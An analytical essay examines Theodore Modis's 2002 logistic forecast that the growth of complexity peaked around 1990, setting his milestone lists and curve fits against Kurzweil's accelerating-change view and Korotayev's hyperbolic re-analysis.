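# Theodore Modis's 2002 forecast that the growth of complexity would slow

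## The question and the historical lists behind it

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), the physicist Theodore Modis argued that the pace of change in the world had peaked around 1990 and would slow from then on. He expected the next turning point on the scale of the Internet to come in the 2030s, and each later one after a longer wait. In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil looked at the same historical dates and concluded that change would keep accelerating.

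Modis grew up in Greece, earned a doctorate in physics at Columbia University and did research at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, according to the author biography for Ingram Academic's *Fortune Favors the Bold*. He then worked as a consultant at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and later founded a forecasting firm. He has sat on the advisory board of *Technological Forecasting & Social Change*, the journal that published the 2002 paper, since 1991, he writes in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

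### Two curves and two singularities

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor at every step, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. A logistic curve, or S-curve, starts out the same way and then levels off at a ceiling. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, gives the rule behind it: the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply freely while they are few, and stop when the grass will feed no more of them. As a formula,

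X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, a sets the steepness of the rise and t₀ is the midpoint. Growth is fastest at the midpoint, or inflection point. After it the total still rises, but by less at each step. A plot of the growth per step therefore has the shape of a bell, which Modis calls the logistic life cycle, and his forecast amounts to saying that the world has reached the top of the bell.

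Logistic and exponential curves are hard to tell apart early on. When a logistic process has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 11 percent higher, a difference that noisy data can easily hide. At the midpoint, the exponential is twice as high.

"Singularity" has two meanings in this debate. In mathematics, it is a point where a quantity becomes infinite, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) uses it for a future period, which he puts at around 2045, when people merge with their technology and vastly extend their intelligence. He expects growth rates to look vertical then but still be finite. This is consistent with exponential growth over calendar time, which has a finite value at every date and so never reaches a mathematical singularity.

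Modis's data can lead to a growth rate that becomes infinite at a finite date, because he counts turning points and not years. Suppose the gaps between turning points last 16 years, then 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, each half as long as the one before. However many gaps follow, their total never exceeds 32 years, so an endless series of turning points would occur before a fixed date. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Modis thought such an outcome absurd and treated that as an argument for the logistic curve.

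### Thirteen lists

Modis wanted to measure how complexity had grown since the big bang, but he admitted that nobody had a practical way to do it. He quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had asked whether a cucumber is more complex than a Cadillac. Modis looked at timing instead. He took from the paleontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould the idea that evolution alternates between long periods of stability and short bursts of change. He reasoned that complexity must therefore rise in steps, each marked by a dated turning point, or milestone.

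Modis drew up his first set of 20 milestones in a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice could be biased, so he looked for lists that other people had made.

Modis ended up with thirteen lists. The longest, with 47 entries, is the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year. The American Museum of Natural History's list has 20 entries and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s has 16. Most of the others came from specialist sources: work by two physicists on the early universe in *Scientific American*, a Los Angeles symposium on the history of life, a university astronomy website, and books on human fossils. The biochemist Paul Boyer, who won a Nobel Prize in 1997, sent his own list. Modis compiled the thirteenth himself, with 25 entries from the big bang to the Internet, partly because the other twelve had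 so little on the twentieth century.

Modis counted 302 dates in all, although the lists printed in the paper's appendix add up to 283. He sorted them into time bins that widen toward the past, since bins of equal width would have put nearly all of human history into one bin. The dates formed clusters, and he took the peak of each cluster as the date of one of 28 "canonical" milestones. Combining the lists also gave him a rough measure of error, because their dates for the same event often differ. For the big bang, they range from 13 to 20 billion years ago.

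### From spacing to complexity

The next step turns dates into amounts of complexity. Modis defines the importance of a milestone as follows:

importance = complexity added × time until the next milestone

The thought is that a turning point matters more if it changes more, and also if the new state of affairs lasts longer before something else overturns it. He then assumes that all the canonical milestones are equally important. Importance becomes a constant, and since his units are arbitrary anyway, the constant can be one. What remains is

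complexity added = 1 / (years until the next milestone)

Modis dates the milestone that groups nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor to 1950, and the next one, the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, to 1995. The gap is 45 years, so the 1950 milestone gets a value of 1/45, or about 0.022. The previous milestone, modern physics together with the car and the airplane, dates to 1900, 50 years before the next, so it gets 1/50, or 0.020.

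The Internet milestone itself has no value yet. Its complexity depends on how long the world waits for milestone 29, and in 2002 nobody could know that. Hence the 28 milestones yield only 27 measurements. A selection, with the dates that Modis printed in 2012 and the arithmetic carried through, looks like this:

| No. | Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next milestone | Complexity added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
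| 1 | Big bang | 15.5 billion | 5.5 billion | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 6 | Cambrian explosion | 429 million | 218 million | 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 12 | Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million | 2.9 million | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 19 | Agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 | 0.00012 |
| 21 | Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 0.00040 |
| 22 | Greek city-states, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 0.0010 |
| 23 | Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 0.0011 |
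| 24 | Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 316 | 0.0032 |
| 25 | Industrial revolution | 223 | 123 | 0.0081 |
| 26 | Modern physics, car, airplane | 100 | 50 | 0.020 |
| 27 | Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 50 | 45 | 0.022 |
| 28 | Internet, human genome | 5 | unknown | none yet |

Oddly, the formula makes an event's complexity depend on which milestone is listed next. Removing milestone 20 (the first cities and techniques for starting fire) widens the gap after agriculture from 8,200 years to about 14,300 and cuts agriculture's complexity by over 40 percent.

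### How much weight the dates can bear

Whether growth is slowing depends on the bottom few rows of the table, which have the least evidence behind them. The dates 1950 and 1995 appear only on Modis's own list. The date 1900 appears on his list and on Boyer's, but Boyer had sent his milestones without dates and Modis filled them in. An error can't be calculated from a single entry, so Modis gave each milestone with only one entry the average error of the others, a choice he called arbitrary.

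The apparent slowdown is sensitive to small changes in dates. From the Renaissance to modern physics, complexity rises about two and a half times at each step, but between 1900 and 1950 it rises by only a tenth. The 1950 milestone combines events from the Second World War to Sputnik. If it is dated to the first atomic bombs, in 1945, the last two gaps become 45 and 50 years, which would mean complexity has already started to fall. If it is dated to Sputnik, in 1957, they become 57 and 38 years, which looks much more like continued acceleration. The table also shows a similar, earlier pause between the Greek city-states and the fall of Rome, after which the milestones began to crowd together again.

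In 2012 Modis acknowledged that some of the timelines were not independent, that the other lists had heavily influenced both his own and the dates he assigned to Boyer's, and that one source was a class assignment a biology professor had put on the Internet. Only Sagan's list covered the whole span with dates. The specialists concentrated on their own fields. In the appendix, Boyer, the biochemist, has no entry between early land plants, 400 million years ago, and the first humans, 2.6 million years ago, while Sagan has ten.

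Modis noticed in 2002 that the calendar format seems to drive the choice of events in Sagan's list. Eight successive entries, from the first fish to the first mammals, are exactly 40 million years apart, which is about one day on a calendar that fits 15 billion years into one year. Sagan's entries for the last five thousand years come every 400 to 500 years, or about one per second of the calendar. Sagan's list, the longest of the thirteen, therefore shows no acceleration in recorded history when taken by itself.

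If bins widen by a constant factor toward the past and each yields one milestone, the milestones will tend to crowd toward the present whatever happened in history. Modis said that his choice of bins was not arbitrary, because he based it on the clusters he saw after trying plots with bins of many sizes. That may be so, but it is hard to tell how much of the smoothness comes from the binning rather than from history.

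Modis assumes, rather than measures, that the milestones are equally important. He argues that because he kept only the biggest milestones, their average importance is high and the differences among them should be small by comparison. Still, it is hard to see the first orangutan as equal in importance to the origin of life. This might not matter much over the whole series, where the gaps shrink by a factor of more than a hundred million. The broad trend survives even if one milestone is really three times as important as another. But among the recent milestones, where the two curves diverge, neighboring values differ by a factor of two and a half at most, so the same error would hide the pattern.

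### Kurzweil's charts

Early in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plots key events of his own choosing, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the number of years until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each mark stands for ten times the one before. The points fall close to a straight line. By his dates, complex cells appeared about two billion years after the origin of life, and the World Wide Web appeared fourteen years after the personal computer.

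Kurzweil plotted together fifteen lists that other people had compiled, to answer the possible objection that anyone can draw such a line by picking the right events. The line got thicker because the compilers disagreed about dates and events, but it kept its direction. He then plotted Modis's 28 canonical milestones as a version of the same data with the noise removed.

Modis built the canonical set of milestones in his 2002 paper from thirteen lists, but later accounts give different numbers. Kurzweil has fifteen because he adds a list by Richard Coren, which Modis had used only as a separate check, and a second list by Modis labeled 2003. Kurzweil's text implies that the canonical milestones came from all fifteen, while the caption of the chart says thirteen. In 2012, Modis described the data as thirteen independent timelines and, a page later, said that only twelve of fifteen were independent.

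The fifteen lists are a good defense against the charge of arbitrary selection for the distant past. Astronomers, paleontologists and museum curators with no theory of acceleration to defend all left long gaps between early events and shorter gaps between later ones. But Kurzweil relied heavily on Modis's choices for the last century, which matters most to any forecast.

### Do recent events only loom larger?

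Combining lists evens out each compiler's quirks but cannot remove a bias they all share, and all of them were looking back from modern times. Modis raised this problem in an afterthought to the 2012 chapter. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged among the milestones because it was just as important as the Internet. Modis wondered whether Thomas Edison, or people a thousand years from now, would agree. Recent events come to mind easily, and the further back one looks, the fewer events society still remembers as important. Modis thought that this alone could explain the whole exponential pattern, in which case there may have been no acceleration.

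Under Modis's formula, counting Facebook as a milestone would remove the hint of a slowdown. The site opened in 2004, so the gap after the Internet would be nine years and the Internet's complexity would be 0.11, five times the value for the previous milestone.

In 2025 Modis recalled that the editor of the 2012 book had objected vehemently to the passage, and he offered a reply to it. He argued that if one picks only a handful of the most important milestones, their importance should last. His fitted curve also depends mostly on the milestones since the Renaissance, too short a period for anyone to have forgotten a great one. People recognized the importance of most of these events at once, or even in advance, as with nuclear energy.

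This addresses the risk of missing an older milestone, and historians are indeed unlikely to have lost track of some eighteenth-century equivalent of the steam engine. But the Facebook story was about the risk of including a recent event that later generations will consider unimportant. Quick recognition doesn't protect against this, since Modis's acquaintance recognized Facebook at once.

Other writers used Kurzweil's chart to make a similar objection. Kevin Drum, in *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), agreed with most of Kurzweil's book but noticed that the line of key events stopped about thirty years before he was writing. When he extended it to the previous month, it implied that world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

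In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly, whom Modis had quoted, made the general argument that the singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer. On Kurzweil's chart, the gap between one event and the next is roughly a fixed fraction of the time left until now, so the gaps must shrink to nothing at the present, whatever the date. Kelly wrote that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same graph in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was upon him.

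Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that exponential growth looks the same everywhere along the curve, but argued that its effects differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared, but the doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed the world. He said he had used "singularity" to mean something like the horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see, and never a point of infinity. He called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because a line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis cannot continue into the future. The charts were meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past.

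Kurzweil seems right on the narrow point about the chart. Kelly's thought experiment also needs an unstated assumption. Someone in 1800 who used the canonical milestones known by then would have seen gaps of 997, 901 and 316 years, and the later gaps of 123, 50 and 45 years would have continued the acceleration. The runaway point would have appeared to be 1800 only if the list had included extra events from the years just before, which have since been forgotten. So Kelly's objection comes down to the one about Facebook. The natural test would be to compare lists that people drew up in 1800 or 1900, which neither Kelly nor Kurzweil did.

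But if the milestones show only that change has accelerated, as Kurzweil's defense holds, they can't be used to predict what comes next, and his forecast has to rest on other trends, such as the growth of computing power over calendar time. Modis, by contrast, used the same dates to make his forecast. He numbered the milestones from 1 to 28, plotted complexity against the number, and extended the curve.

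## The two curve fits and a later re-analysis

A plot of complexity against calendar time would be unreadable because the gaps between the canonical milestones range from 5.5 billion years to 45 years. The line would be flat for nearly its whole length and then go straight up. In 2002 Modis concluded that no exponential or logistic function of time could describe such growth, so he put each milestone's number on the horizontal axis instead. The big bang is number 1, agriculture is 19 and the Internet is 28, and neighboring milestones are one step apart however many years separate them.

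To work out dates, Modis reversed the formula for complexity. If a milestone adds 0.02 units of complexity, the next one should follow 1/0.02, or 50, years later.

The drawback is that a milestone's position on this axis is only its place in the list. Adding one overlooked event from the Middle Ages would move every later milestone one place to the right and change the shape of the curve.

### Two formulas and a test

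With x as the milestone number, the two fitted curves for complexity are

exponential: e^(0.7554x − 23.749)

logistic life cycle: Ma / [(1 + e^(−a(x − x₀))) × (1 + e^(a(x − x₀)))], with a = 0.7735, M = 0.1375 and x₀ = 27.89

Under the exponential, each milestone adds 2.13 times as much complexity as the one before, without limit. The logistic life cycle climbs at nearly the same rate until it nears its peak at milestone 27.89, then falls as steeply as it rose. Milestone 27 dates to 1950 and milestone 28 to 1995, so the peak corresponds to about 1990, when Modis says change peaked. The peak's height is Ma/4, or 0.0266, so milestones on this curve are always at least about 38 years apart.

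Modis compared the curves with a chi-square test. He divided each point's distance from the curve by the point's margin of error, squared the results and added them up to get chi-square. If the curve is right and the margins are realistic, chi-square should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is the number of points minus the number of adjustable constants. There were 27 measurements. The exponential has two constants, so it has 25 degrees of freedom, and its chi-square is 28.3. The logistic has three constants and 24 degrees of freedom, and its chi-square is 20.2.

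Modis reported these results as confidence levels of 30 percent for the exponential and 70 percent for the logistic. The 30 percent means that if growth really were exponential, random errors would produce a misfit at least this large 30 percent of the time. The two figures are not the odds that each curve is true, although they happen to add up to 100. Both are well above the 5 percent level below which statisticians usually reject a curve. The exponential would reach that level at a chi-square of about 38.

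A sharper comparison of the two fits favors Modis. The exponential is a special case of the logistic life cycle in which the peak is infinitely far in the future. Allowing the peak to be a finite distance away adds one constant and lowers chi-square by 8.1. If there were no peak, chance would produce a drop that large less than once in a hundred tries. But this calculation depends on the margins of error being accurate, and Modis warned that they don't account for large disagreements between sources about the date of the same event, or for differences in importance between milestones.

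### The forecasts

The curves look alike up to the present and then diverge. The table gives the dates as Modis printed them in 2012, counted from the Internet milestone in 1995.

| Milestone | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

The 2002 paper gave the first three logistic dates as 2038, 2083 and 2152. Modis calculated a gap of 38 years after the Internet milestone but counted it from 2000, so every date was about five years late, though the error did not affect the fitted curve.

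In the logistic fit, the gaps between milestones soon become very long. The 2002 table continues to milestone 37, and the next milestone would come 10,800 years later. From the exponential fit, Modis calculated that within 25 years turning points as important as the Internet would be arriving every five days. He added that people still alive in 2026 would have witnessed all the change that can ever take place.

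### The last data point

The two curves give very different forecasts, so it matters which milestones distinguish them. The next table converts the fitted complexities back into years and lists them beside the gaps in Modis's data.

| Milestone | Actual years to next | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Zero, fall of Rome | 901 | 587 | 432 |
| 24 Renaissance | 316 | 276 | 210 |
| 25 Industrial revolution | 123 | 130 | 108 |
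| 26 Modern physics | 50 | 61 | 62 |
| 27 Nuclear energy, DNA | 45 | 29 | 42 |
| 28 Internet | unknown | 13 | 38 |

From the fall of Rome to the industrial revolution, the exponential is closer to the actual gaps. The curves nearly coincide at milestone 26. The logistic does clearly better only at milestone 27, where the actual gap is 45 years, the logistic gives 42 and the exponential gives 29. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) acknowledged that the two fits describe the data about equally well except for this most recent point.

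The point depends on two dates that Modis chose himself. If he had dated the milestone after 1950 to about 1979 instead of 1995, the point would lie on the exponential. Someone who considered the personal computer, not the Internet, the real turning point could reasonably have chosen a date very close to that. The date could also be later, because Modis grouped the Internet with the sequencing of the human genome, and scientists announced the first draft of the genome in 2000. Dating the milestone by the genome alone would make the gap 50 years and put the point below both curves.

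The margin of error on this point is equally uncertain, because Modis assigned an arbitrary average margin to milestones with a single entry. In a chi-square test, doubling a point's margin of error cuts its contribution to a quarter. A wider margin here would have removed much of the logistic's advantage.

In 2012 Modis called both the slightly better fit and the position of the last point "weak arguments". He put more weight on the forecasts, because the exponential required a new milestone in 2009 and he saw no obvious candidate.

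### From exponential to hyperbola

On Modis's exponential fit, each gap between milestones is e^(−0.7554), or 0.47, times as long as the one before. The gaps after 1995 would last 13.4 years, then 6.3, 3.0, 1.4, 0.7 and so on. Even infinitely many of them would add up to only 13.4 / (1 − 0.47), or about 25 years, so the series would end by about 2020.

The same sum works from any milestone. The time left until the final date is always the next gap divided by 0.53. Complexity is one divided by that gap, so

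complexity = 1.89 / (t* − t)

where t is the date of the milestone and t* the final date. This is hyperbolic growth, with a mathematical singularity at t*. An exponential in milestone number and a hyperbola in calendar time are therefore the same curve.

### Korotayev's re-analysis

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted the hyperbola directly. Andrey Korotayev, who works in Moscow on mathematical models of history, used Modis's list without the big bang, as Kurzweil had. He divided one year by each gap to get a rate of milestones per year, which is Modis's complexity under another name. Then he looked for the end date that gave the closest fit, and found

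rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

with an R-squared of 0.999. R-squared is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. The formula gives about one milestone per century around 1829, two hundred years before the end date, and one per millennium around the year 29.

Korotayev's curve fits the last data point much better than Modis's exponential did. It gives a gap of 38 years after 1950, against the actual 45. The fit is better partly because Korotayev's formula uses the date of each milestone, while Modis's uses only its number. Much of the 2002 fit's case against runaway growth therefore depends on how one fits the runaway curve.

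Korotayev then fitted a curve to a second list, about twenty "biospheric revolutions" from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc. The physicist Alexander Panov of Moscow State University had compiled it without knowing of Modis's work. Panov relied mostly on Russian scholarship, and the version Korotayev used had no sources in common with Modis's list. Many of the events also differ. Yet the best curve for Panov's list was almost the same, 1.886 divided by the time left until 2027, again with an R-squared of 0.999. Korotayev writes that he had doubted both lists until he saw this match, which persuaded him that a simple law of acceleration has held on Earth for four billion years.

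### Why the fit looks so good

An R-squared of 0.999 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because this kind of plot produces it very easily. Both axes come from the same dates. One shows the time from a milestone to the next one, and the other shows the time from that milestone to a point near the present, which includes the first interval. In Modis's list, for example, agriculture is 19,200 years old, and that figure includes the 8,200 years to the next milestone.

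For every milestone before 1950, the gap to the next milestone is between 35 and 75 percent of the time from that milestone to the year 2000. The points must therefore stay within a narrow band around a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. The line covers about eight powers of ten, so a typical scatter of around 20 percent is invisible, and the R-squared works out to about 0.999. That R-squared confirms that the gaps shrank roughly in proportion to the time remaining until 2000. It provides almost no evidence on whether the latest gap is a little too long, which is the point in dispute.

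Modis made a related objection to Kurzweil in 2012. He pointed out that two straight lines, one nearly vertical and one nearly horizontal, are perfectly correlated even though neither describes the other well, and he preferred chi-square for that reason. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he judged a new logistic fit to 14 human milestones by its R-squared of 0.980. He also checked the slope and intercept of the relation between fit and data, which would detect the mismatch in his two-line example. But the first eight of the thirteen measured values are close to zero compared with the rest, so the result depends mainly on fitting a curve with three adjustable constants to the other five.

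The match between Modis's and Panov's lists is better evidence than R-squared, because two people who had not consulted each other found similar acceleration over billions of years. Their agreement on the end date is less impressive. Both lists have a milestone at 1950 and another in the 1990s (1995 for Modis and 1991 for Panov), so it is not very surprising that both curves end within a few decades of the last entry. Panov's own calculation, which used a different method, had put the singularity in 2004.

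### A runaway curve read as a turning point

Korotayev takes the 2029 date to mean that the old pattern must stop holding around then, not that anything will become infinite. He argues that a slowdown began some decades earlier. He therefore agrees with Modis about the direction of future change, although he uses the formula that Modis rejected.

Korotayev's main reason is the history of world population. In 1960 the biophysicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that population since the year 1 had followed a hyperbola that would become infinite on November 13, 2026. The pattern held for about another decade, but from the early 1970s growth fell further and further below the curve, and the population now seems to be approaching a ceiling. Korotayev expects the milestones to depart from their curve in the same way.

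There is some reason to link the two, since more people means more potential inventors, and inventions allow the population to grow. Korotayev cites calculations by Alexey Fomin that population rose by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between successive human-era revolutions on Panov's list, about the same factor by which the gaps between them shrank. If population drives the pace of change, its slowdown should eventually slow the milestones too. But population can't explain the acceleration before there were people, and the argument assumes that the number of human minds will continue to determine the pace of change. The turning point also comes entirely from the analogy, because the formula itself has no slowdown before 2029.

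In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) keeps the dates 2027 and 2029 and adds a series for the early universe. In that series, the rate of change falls as the time since the big bang increases, with an R-squared of 0.999996. The caution about shared axes applies here too, but the falling rate is hard to reconcile with Modis's proposal of a single law of growth from the very beginning. Modis's own data could not have shown an early slowdown because he had grouped quarks, protons, neutrons and the first atoms with the big bang as one milestone.

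### Coren's list

A reviewer of the 2002 paper pointed Modis to a similar list by Richard Coren, an electrical engineer at Drexel University. Coren's list has 13 events, from the big bang to digital computing. Modis fitted a logistic life cycle to it and found a midpoint of 12.83, or about 1860. He called this exceptionally good agreement with 1990, given how few events the list has, but also said that such agreement must be considered fortuitous.

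Coren had drawn a different conclusion from the same events. In *Empirical Evidence for a Law of Information Growth* (2001), he plotted their ages on a logarithmic scale and found a straight line, with each age about 4.6 times smaller than the one before. Printing and computing fell below the line until he measured all ages from about 2135 instead of the present. He therefore expected the series to converge on that year, perhaps with a change in the mode of evolution. He also wrote that his theory had guided the choice of events, so the list is poor independent evidence for any curve fitted to it.

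Coren's list also shows no slowdown at its end. By his dates, about 3,400 years passed between writing and printing, and 500 between printing and digital computing. The last gap is about a seventh of the one before it, a larger reduction than the list's average.

The midpoint also falls suspiciously close to the end of each list. It is 12.83 out of 13 for Coren's events and 27.89 out of 28 for the canonical milestones. In the fits to 14 human milestones that Modis published in 2025, it is 13.75 or 13.71, depending on which events he counts. The corresponding peak dates are 1860, 1990 and about 2015, each just before the last entry. This suggests that the peak may depend more on where a list ends than on history, but it is not conclusive because the lists differ in other ways.

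### Seven smaller curves and the age of the universe

Modis also saw that the points alternate between steep stretches and flatter ones, and he drew seven small S-curves over them. He named these phases cosmic, geological, hominization, *Homo sapiens*, modern human, civilization and scientific. The last begins with the Renaissance, is steepest around the time of the steam engine and levels off by about 1900. On this reading, complexity grew at a high but fairly constant rate in the twentieth century, and Modis expected the rate to fall in the next phase.

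Modis drew the seven S-curves to guide the eye. He did not fit them statistically, because each stretch had too few points and too much scatter. Fitting seven S-curves would require 21 constants for 27 measurements, and almost any bumpy rising line could be divided up this way. The curves also weaken his main conclusion, because each of the first six phases leveled off before another rise, so a seventh plateau is no particular reason to expect a fall.

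Modis's most ambitious inference was that the universe is halfway through its life and has roughly another 15 billion years to go. A logistic life cycle is symmetrical, so if the peak was around 1990, the gaps between future milestones should mirror those between past ones, growing from decades to billions of years. The 15 billion years is the time span of his list of past milestones, projected forward. But all the data lie on the rising side of the curve, and the symmetry comes from the formula he chose. The curve also never reaches zero, so it does not specify an end.

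The implied end date depends on which milestone comes first. In his 2024 paper, Modis noted that leaving out the first two milestones hardly changes the fit. The list then begins with the formation of the Earth, about 4 billion years ago in his dates, and he saw rough support in the Sun being near the middle of its life. His 2026 list begins with the domestication of fire, 700,000 years ago. If the present is again near the midpoint, the end would be only about 700,000 years away.

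## Whether growth must level off: Modis's theory and Kurzweil's reply

Modis based his forecast partly on curve fits and partly on his view that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a review of Kurzweil's book, he wrote that there were too many uncertainties to take the fits seriously, but he still expected a slowdown.

### Why complexity might have a limit

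In 2002 Modis gave two reasons to expect complexity to follow a logistic curve, the S-curve that should result when something multiplies but has a limit. The first was that complexity can multiply, much as rabbits do, because a complex organism creates a niche for other complex things. The second came from Stuart Kauffman, a theorist of complex systems. A network becomes more complex as its parts gain connections, and up to a point this helps it to evolve. Beyond that point, further connections make it less able to adapt, which Kauffman called the "complexity catastrophe".

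Modis also described history as a Darwinian competition. The competing population is complexity, its members are the pieces that milestones add, and the scarce resource is the final total of complexity. The analogy with rabbits fails because nobody can measure this resource separately. A biologist can measure the grass in a field without counting the rabbits, but the final total of complexity is just the ceiling of the fitted curve. Fisher and Severini (2025), two scholars of government at Georgetown University, make a similar objection in *Making AI Inevitable*. They accept logistic curves for quantities with a built-in maximum, such as the percentage of people who use the Internet, but write that such a model "assumes what it tries to explain" when applied to the whole of history.

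Kauffman's idea is also about how densely a system is connected, but it gives no way to tell how close the world is to the danger point. People can also loosen connections that have become a burden, as when a company splits into divisions.

### Exponentials as young S-curves

In the 2006 review, Modis made the broader claim that every exponential in nature is the early part of a logistic curve. Even an explosion, he wrote, has a beginning, a maturity and an end. If he is right, a trend that still looks exponential has a ceiling, and one can ask how far away it is.

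In the 2012 chapter, Modis compared a logistic curve with the exponential that matches it early on. If p is the share of the ceiling already reached, the exponential is higher than the logistic by the fraction

gap = p / (1 − p)

When p is 0.13, the gap between the two curves is 15 percent. Modis judged that nobody could confuse curves that far apart. The ceiling at that moment is 1/0.13, or about 7.7, times the current level. Modis put it at about seven times.

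The arithmetic is right, but it gives only a minimum for the ceiling. If a trend still looks exponential, its ceiling is at least seven times its current level, but it could be a million times that level. The trend would then differ from a true exponential by only one part in a million today, which is far too little to detect.

Modis based his upper limit on a trend's remaining growth on seedlings. A tree that has reached less than a tenth of its final height is easy prey for rabbits, and he reasoned that a process below 10 percent of its potential cannot seriously affect society either. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, he combined this with his lower limit and concluded that any trend that looks explosive today would have only a factor of 7 to 10 left to grow. He could think of none that warranted particular concern on that basis.

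This is a weak argument, because a process affects society through its actual size, whatever its eventual ceiling. Some of Modis's own examples also contradict the rule. He wrote in the 2012 chapter that American oil production had reached about 7 percent of its ceiling by the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses for personal transport. In 2006, when he set a looser limit on further growth, a factor of just under 100, he had put Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, at about 3 percent of its ceiling.

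World population shows how hard it is to estimate a ceiling from early data. In the 2006 review, Modis fitted a curve to twentieth-century figures and got a ceiling of 9 billion people. In 2012 he fitted a curve to figures going back to the time of Christ and got 1,750 billion, by the year 2700. He put the uncertainty on the second number at up to 75 percent either way, but the two ceilings differ by a factor of nearly 200. He did not dismiss the larger one. He thought further S-curves might follow the present one, and cited a calculation that the Earth could support a trillion people.

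The review also contains a second estimate of when change would peak. Kurzweil had said the world was at the "knee" of the exponential, where growth starts to look explosive. Modis pointed out that an exponential has no knee, since the apparent bend moves with the scale of the graph. But he accepted the idea for the sake of argument and let complexity rise by a factor of just under 100. This moved the midpoint from about 1990 to milestone 32, around 2020, by which time milestones would be arriving every six months.

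Modis called the two estimates "in good agreement considering the crudeness of the methods", but under one the Internet has no successor until 2033, while under the other it has four by 2020. His theory implies only an eventual slowdown, which he concluded in the review would most likely begin between 2006 and 2045.

### S-curves inside larger ones

One objection is that when one technology levels off, another takes over. In the 2012 chapter, Modis replied that successive S-curves trace out a larger S-curve, or envelope, which also levels off. His examples were the discovery of the stable chemical elements, in four waves over three centuries, and the building of Italy's railways, in three waves. He also expected a lull between waves.

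In Modis's model, the waves last longest in the middle of the envelope and get shorter toward both ends, so shortening product lives are a sign that a technology is nearing exhaustion. He imagined a laborer loading computers onto trucks who notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to. From this alone, the laborer could deduce that the technology was about 87 percent exhausted.

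Both historical examples have a natural limit, because the number of stable elements and the size of Italy are fixed. It is less clear what would limit technology as a whole.

The rule about shortening waves also fits the milestones poorly. The main growth of Modis's "cosmic" phase lasted 5.2 billion years, and that of the "geological" phase 630 million, about an eighth as long. According to his own table, a drop that large means that the envelope was already more than 96 percent complete hundreds of millions of years before the first humans. Counting milestones instead of years avoids this problem, but the rule is about lengths of time, so it then can't support his forecast.

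Modis also argued that society restrains runaway trends. American car accidents killed near 24 people per 100,000 a year from the mid-1920s for over half a century, despite a huge rise in the number of cars. Using data up to 1988, he projected that AIDS would level off at 2.3 percent of American deaths, and by 1995 it roughly had. He also expected demand for computing power to disappear, as demand for ever thinner pocket calculators had. The AIDS forecast was a success for the method, but the calculator comparison is less convincing, since a calculator has one use and people keep finding new uses for cheaper computing.

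### Kurzweil's reply

In a response published alongside Modis's chapter, Kurzweil accused him of attacking a straw man. He wrote that he had never claimed that every exponential lasts, and that his book made the same point about S-curves "in almost the same language". Modis had admitted in 2006 that he gave up on the book around page 150, though his review does discuss what Kurzweil says about limits near the end.

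Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" applies only to information technology. Each method of computing, which he calls a paradigm, grows slowly, then fast, and then levels off, and engineers move to another. In the 1950s they kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. Transistors replaced the tubes, and integrated circuits followed. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional chips to come next and said that manufacturers already used stacked designs for memory and image sensing. He thought logistic growth suits a species of fixed design that competes for local resources, but that technology escapes that limit because each paradigm is more powerful than the one before.

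Kurzweil therefore thought that Modis had measured the wrong things. The number of transistors on a chip belongs to a single paradigm. The number of Internet users has to level off because there are only so many people, so Kurzweil would count bits instead. GDP, car accidents, AIDS cases and nuclear power are not information technologies. For computing, he thought the right measure was price-performance, or calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar. By his figures, which ran to 2008, this had grown at least exponentially for well over a century.

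Kurzweil accepted that physics sets a final limit, because every calculation takes some matter and energy. But he estimated that computing could still improve trillions of times over, and said it had already improved that much since it began.

Software was improving too. Kurzweil cited an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimization. With the computers and methods of 1988, a production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve. In 2003 it could be solved in about a minute, 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. Kurzweil added that his main thesis was about progress in copying the methods of the human brain, which Modis had not mentioned.

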